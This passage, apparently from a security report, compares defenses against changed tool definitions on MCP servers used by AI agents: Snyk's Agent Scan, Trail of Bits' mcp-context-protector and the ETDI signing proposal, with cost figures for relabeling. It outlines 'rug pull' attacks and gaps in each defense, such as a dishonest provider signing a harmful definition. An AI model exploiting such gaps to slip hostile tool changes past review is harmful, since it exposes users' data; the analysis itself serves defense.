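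Relabeling servers only when they change is also much cheaper than relabeling everything. Bharti counted 15,805 changes to registry records in 88.6 days, or about 178 a day. At the Arizona system's cost of $1.65 per server, relabeling after each change would cost about $290 a day, compared with $31,000 for one pass over all 18,966 entries. This is only a rough guide, because many record changes leave the tools alone, and a remote server can change its tools without changing its record.

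### What existing systems do

None of the three systems below is documented as comparing a tool's old and new roles.

| | Agent Scan, background mode | mcp-context-protector | ETDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Snyk product | Beta release, July 2025 | Proposal with a demonstration, June 2025 |
| When it checks | At regular intervals | Whenever the server's definitions pass through it | When the application receives a new or changed definition |
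| Response to a change | Report to a security team | Block the tool until the user approves it | Ask the user to approve the tool again |
| Information about roles | Role labels or risk scores | None | Permissions declared by the provider |

In background mode, Agent Scan reports to Snyk's enterprise platform, where a company's security team can see the results for all its machines. Each scan sends the tool descriptions for analysis again, so the labels are probably no older than the last scan. The team would still have to notice for itself if, for example, a server's private-data score had risen since the previous week.

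The security firm Trail of Bits describes its program mcp-context-protector in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). The program sits between the application and the server, so it receives a changed definition before the model does. It blocks a new server until the user reviews and approves its tools and instructions, then saves the approved configuration. If a tool's description or parameters change later, or a new tool appears, the program blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

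This closes the gap that mcp-scan's pinning leaves between scans. But the program would block `read_file` for the harmless rewording as well as for the added web access. Trail of Bits acknowledges that frequent updates will tire users, who may then miss a hostile change or stop using the program. It suggests that companies have security engineers review changes centrally. Comparing roles could shorten that review by putting the few edits that add a role first.

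ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would change MCP. The provider signs each tool definition with a private cryptographic key, and the application checks the signature to confirm who wrote the definition and that nobody else has altered it. Any change requires a new signed version. If the content changes under the same version number, the application logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. A definition can also include a hash of the service contract, which formally describes the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. A change to the contract then requires a new version even if the tool's description stays the same.

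The signature protects users from outsiders who alter a definition, but a dishonest provider holds the key and can sign a harmful one. Bhatt and colleagues present the contract hash as a defense against rug pulls. However, the contract covers only the requests that the service accepts, not everything its code does, so the wallpaper provider in their example could start uploading documents without changing the contract. ETDI also needs providers to manage keys and applications to check signatures, and Trail of Bits notes that MCP servers don't have to run such infrastructure today. ETDI's permission lists would still help a labeler. If a new version of `read_file` asked for internet access, the application could point to the added permission instead of showing the user two versions of the text.
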